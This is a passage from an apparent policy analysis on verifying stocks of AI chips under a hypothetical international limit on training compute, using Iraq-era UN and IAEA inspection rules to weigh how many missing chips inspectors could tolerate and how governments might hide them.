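The missing chips are 0.75 per cent of the total. To judge whether that is too many, inspectors need to know what somebody could do with them. Suppose the agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and developers achieve 40 per cent of that speed in practice. The smallest banned run would then take:

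10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

A developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need roughly 32,000 chips. If that is the significant quantity, 15,000 chips are less than half of it, and the account could close under a rule borrowed from nuclear accounting.

Unlike a bomb-maker with too little plutonium, who gains nothing by waiting, a developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. The same run could be completed with 15,000 chips in about 193 days. The significant quantity for chips therefore depends on the time allowed, and 90 days is reasonable only if inspectors could discover a hidden run and governments could respond within that time. The IAEA faces a similar question when it decides how often to inspect. It estimates that a country would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, but 3 to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium.

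The result is also very sensitive to the other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Time needed with 15,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10²⁶, original chips | 32,000 | 193 days |
| Limit of 10²⁶, chips 2.5 times as fast | 13,000 | 77 days |
| Limit of 10²⁷, original chips | 320,000 | 5.3 years |
| Limit of 10²⁵, original chips | 3,200 | 19 days |
| Limit of 10²⁴, original chips | 320 | 46 hours |

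Chips 2.15 times as fast would be enough to reverse the verdict, and so would a lower limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set a strict limit: one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The same 15,000 missing chips would be a minor discrepancy under the highest limit but an emergency under the lowest. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on the limit before they could sensibly set a tolerance for missing chips.

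Gaps in different countries might also add up. If two allied governments each hid 15,000 chips and used them together, they could finish the run in 96 days. To deal with small violations that combine into a large one, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each part at half the overall figure. That would reduce the significant quantity here to about 16,000 chips, and the account would only just pass.

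The figure of 15,000 is based on inspectors checking every chip. If they checked a random sample instead, their estimate would have a margin of error, as a measurement of plutonium does. Suppose they picked 1,000 serial numbers from the declaration and could not find 2 per cent of those chips. They would still estimate that 40,000 chips had not been seen, but with a 95 per cent margin of about 17,000 either way. After subtracting the 25,000 scrapped chips, the number missing could be anything from none to about 32,000, a full significant quantity. With a sample of 10,000, the margin would fall to about 5,500 and the upper estimate to 20,500. A tolerance should therefore apply to the upper estimate, because otherwise a country could benefit from restricting how many chips inspectors checked.

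### Applying the Iraqi rules

The rules different bodies proposed for Iraq depend on how many items are missing and why. To apply them, assume the country explains its 15,000 missing chips as follows. These figures are also invented.

| Missing chips | The country's explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Old chips failed, and their owners sent them for recycling | Invoices that give only the weight of the scrap |
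| 5,000 | Small companies bought them before the agreement and later closed | Sales records, but no later location |
| 4,000 | An exporter shipped new chips to a buyer abroad | Shipping papers, but the buyer denies receiving them |

The rules would give different answers, and only some of the answers would change if the limit on training were lower.

| Closing rule | With a limit of 10²⁶ operations | With a limit of 10²⁴ operations |
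|---|---|---|
| Resolve every priority issue | Keep the account open | Keep the account open |
| Establish a coherent picture | Close it | Close it |
| Move the remainder to monitoring | Close it and keep searching | A run could finish before monitors noticed |
| Complete tasks within 120 days | Wait, then judge progress | A run could finish long before the deadline |
| Rank the gaps by danger | Trace the exported chips first | Treat all three gaps as urgent |

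UNSCOM's January 1999 rule, which required every priority issue to be resolved, would keep the account open because of the recycled chips. Inspectors cannot identify the chips in two tonnes of scrap from an invoice, just as they could not tell from Iraq's melted blocks of metal how many turbo-pumps had gone into them. An honest country would fail this test if its recyclers had kept poor records. It would also have a reason to forge destruction certificates, which might satisfy inspectors without showing where the chips had gone. A rival government could exploit the rule by refusing to accept that any issue was resolved, especially if an open account gave it an excuse to keep export controls.

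The IAEA treated Iraq's nuclear file as closed because the known parts of the programme fitted together. Inspectors could apply the same rule to chips by comparing purchases with electricity use, network equipment, staff and the models that developers had produced. But a chip and its cooling need about a kilowatt, so the 1,960,000 chips that inspectors saw would use about 1,960 megawatts and the missing ones about 15. Electricity records with an error of 1 per cent, or about 20 megawatts, could not reveal the difference. The evidence would fit together whether or not the missing chips were in a hidden data centre, and a country could cheat by keeping each diversion small. The comparison would be much more useful for finding 200,000 hidden chips, which would use about 200 megawatts.

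**Moving the remainder to monitoring.** Amorim's panel wanted inspectors to assume that Iraq might still have what it could not account for, and to watch for its use. This rule suits chips better than it suited mustard shells, because hidden chips have to run for months to train a large model. If monitors had a 20 per cent chance each month of finding a secret data centre, they would have a 49 per cent chance of finding it during a three-month run and a 74 per cent chance during a six-month run:

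1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent; 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74 per cent

A run takes longer on fewer chips, which gives monitors more time, but a smaller site may also be harder to find. A government could get around this rule by leaving its hidden chips switched off until it had collected many more, or until it was ready to expel the inspectors.

In March 2003 governments proposed deadlines for Iraq to complete disarmament tasks, ranging from days to about four months. A 120-day programme for AI chips might require a country to trace exported chips, arrange interviews with recyclers and hand over the records of closed companies. The country could exploit this programme by finishing the easy tasks and promising progress on the rest. A hostile government could insist on an impossible task, such as producing serial numbers that the recyclers never wrote down.

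The deadline would also have to be shorter than the training run that inspectors feared. If a secret run of 193 days started on the first day, inspectors would have 73 days left to act when the deadline passed. With the faster chips, the run would have finished six weeks before the deadline. Scher and colleagues handle this well in their timetable for finding existing chips. If training is somewhat more efficient and the limit is 10²⁴ operations, as they assume, a group of 1,000 H100-equivalents would take about 12 days to reach the limit, and countries would have to register such groups by day 10. A group of 100 would take 117 days, and countries would have to register it by day 100.

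**Ranking by danger.** UNMOVIC chose its key tasks by how dangerous an item would be if it existed. A simple count of chips hides such differences. Suppose the recycled chips were old models with 0.3 times the assumed speed and the exported ones were new models with five times the speed:

(6,000 × 0.3) + (5,000 × 1) + (4,000 × 5) = 26,800 standard chips

Together, the missing chips could finish the banned run in 108 days. If inspectors traced the 4,000 exported chips, the rest would need 425 days. Tracing this group, the smallest, would therefore remove most of the danger, and the Council's successors could reasonably tolerate some doubt about the recyclers. A country could game this rule by registering new chips as older models, so that inspectors gave them a low priority when they disappeared. To catch this, inspectors would need to test some chips as well as read their labels.

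### Where the comparison with Iraq breaks down

Serial numbers should make chips easier to account for than most of Iraq's weapons. They helped inspectors account for the imported Scuds, but much of the chemical and biological material was measured in litres and tonnes. With a complete register, inspectors could give customs officers and repair shops a list of the 15,000 particular chips to look for. Double counting, which may explain some of Iraq's missing warheads, would show up as a repeated serial number.

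Labels can be forged, though. In written testimony to a US congressional committee, Allen cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers before an inspection. Comparing serial numbers between sites would not expose the copies if the original servers were at a site inspectors never visited. Baker and colleagues suggest identifiers that are hard to fake, and inspectors would probably need a way to read them from the chip itself.

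The small number of manufacturers also makes a count easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could compare a country's declared total with records from several suppliers. Epoch AI already does a rough version of this check by comparing chip sales with the supply of silicon wafers, memory and packaging, allowing for manufacturing delays and unsold stock. The check is weaker when a country makes its own chips, because its government may be able to influence the supplier's records.

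Continuing production makes it harder to set a closing point for chips. Iraq's banned stocks were supposed to stop growing in 1991, so inspectors could keep working on the same gap, but new chips arrive all the time. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that shipments of Google's AI chips by one supplier, Broadcom, had doubled in a quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, as much computing power as the entire hypothetical balance. If inspectors accepted a gap of 0.75 per cent in every quarterly delivery of that size, they would lose track of 60,000 H100-equivalents in a year. A tolerance would therefore have to cover the accumulated gap, and an account could be closed only up to a certain date.

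Time affects a gap in a chip account in two opposite ways. Hidden chips wear out, so the gap shrinks even if nobody finds them. If a fifth of the missing chips failed each year, about 7,700 of the 15,000 would still work after three years. But developers also learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that had needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴, and the surviving 7,700 chips could train it in two weeks. The gap in Iraq's botulinum toxin account became less important because the toxin lost its strength in storage, but a gap in a chip account could become more dangerous even as the chips failed, unless governments also managed to slow research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

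Inspectors can also look for the power, cooling and fast connections that chips need. In one building, 15,000 chips would use about 15 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images, but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A government could therefore split its 15,000 chips among 15 ordinary-looking buildings, though it would then have to train a model over the connections between them, which is slower and more difficult. Baker and colleagues say developers are getting better at this. Even without splitting the chips up, a determined government might manage to disguise the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

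All of these calculations assume that the danger lies in training a new model. A government that already had a dangerous model could start running copies on its hidden chips at once, without months of work or fast connections between buildings. The missing chips would then be much more like Iraq's mustard shells, ready for immediate use, and monitoring would give far less warning.
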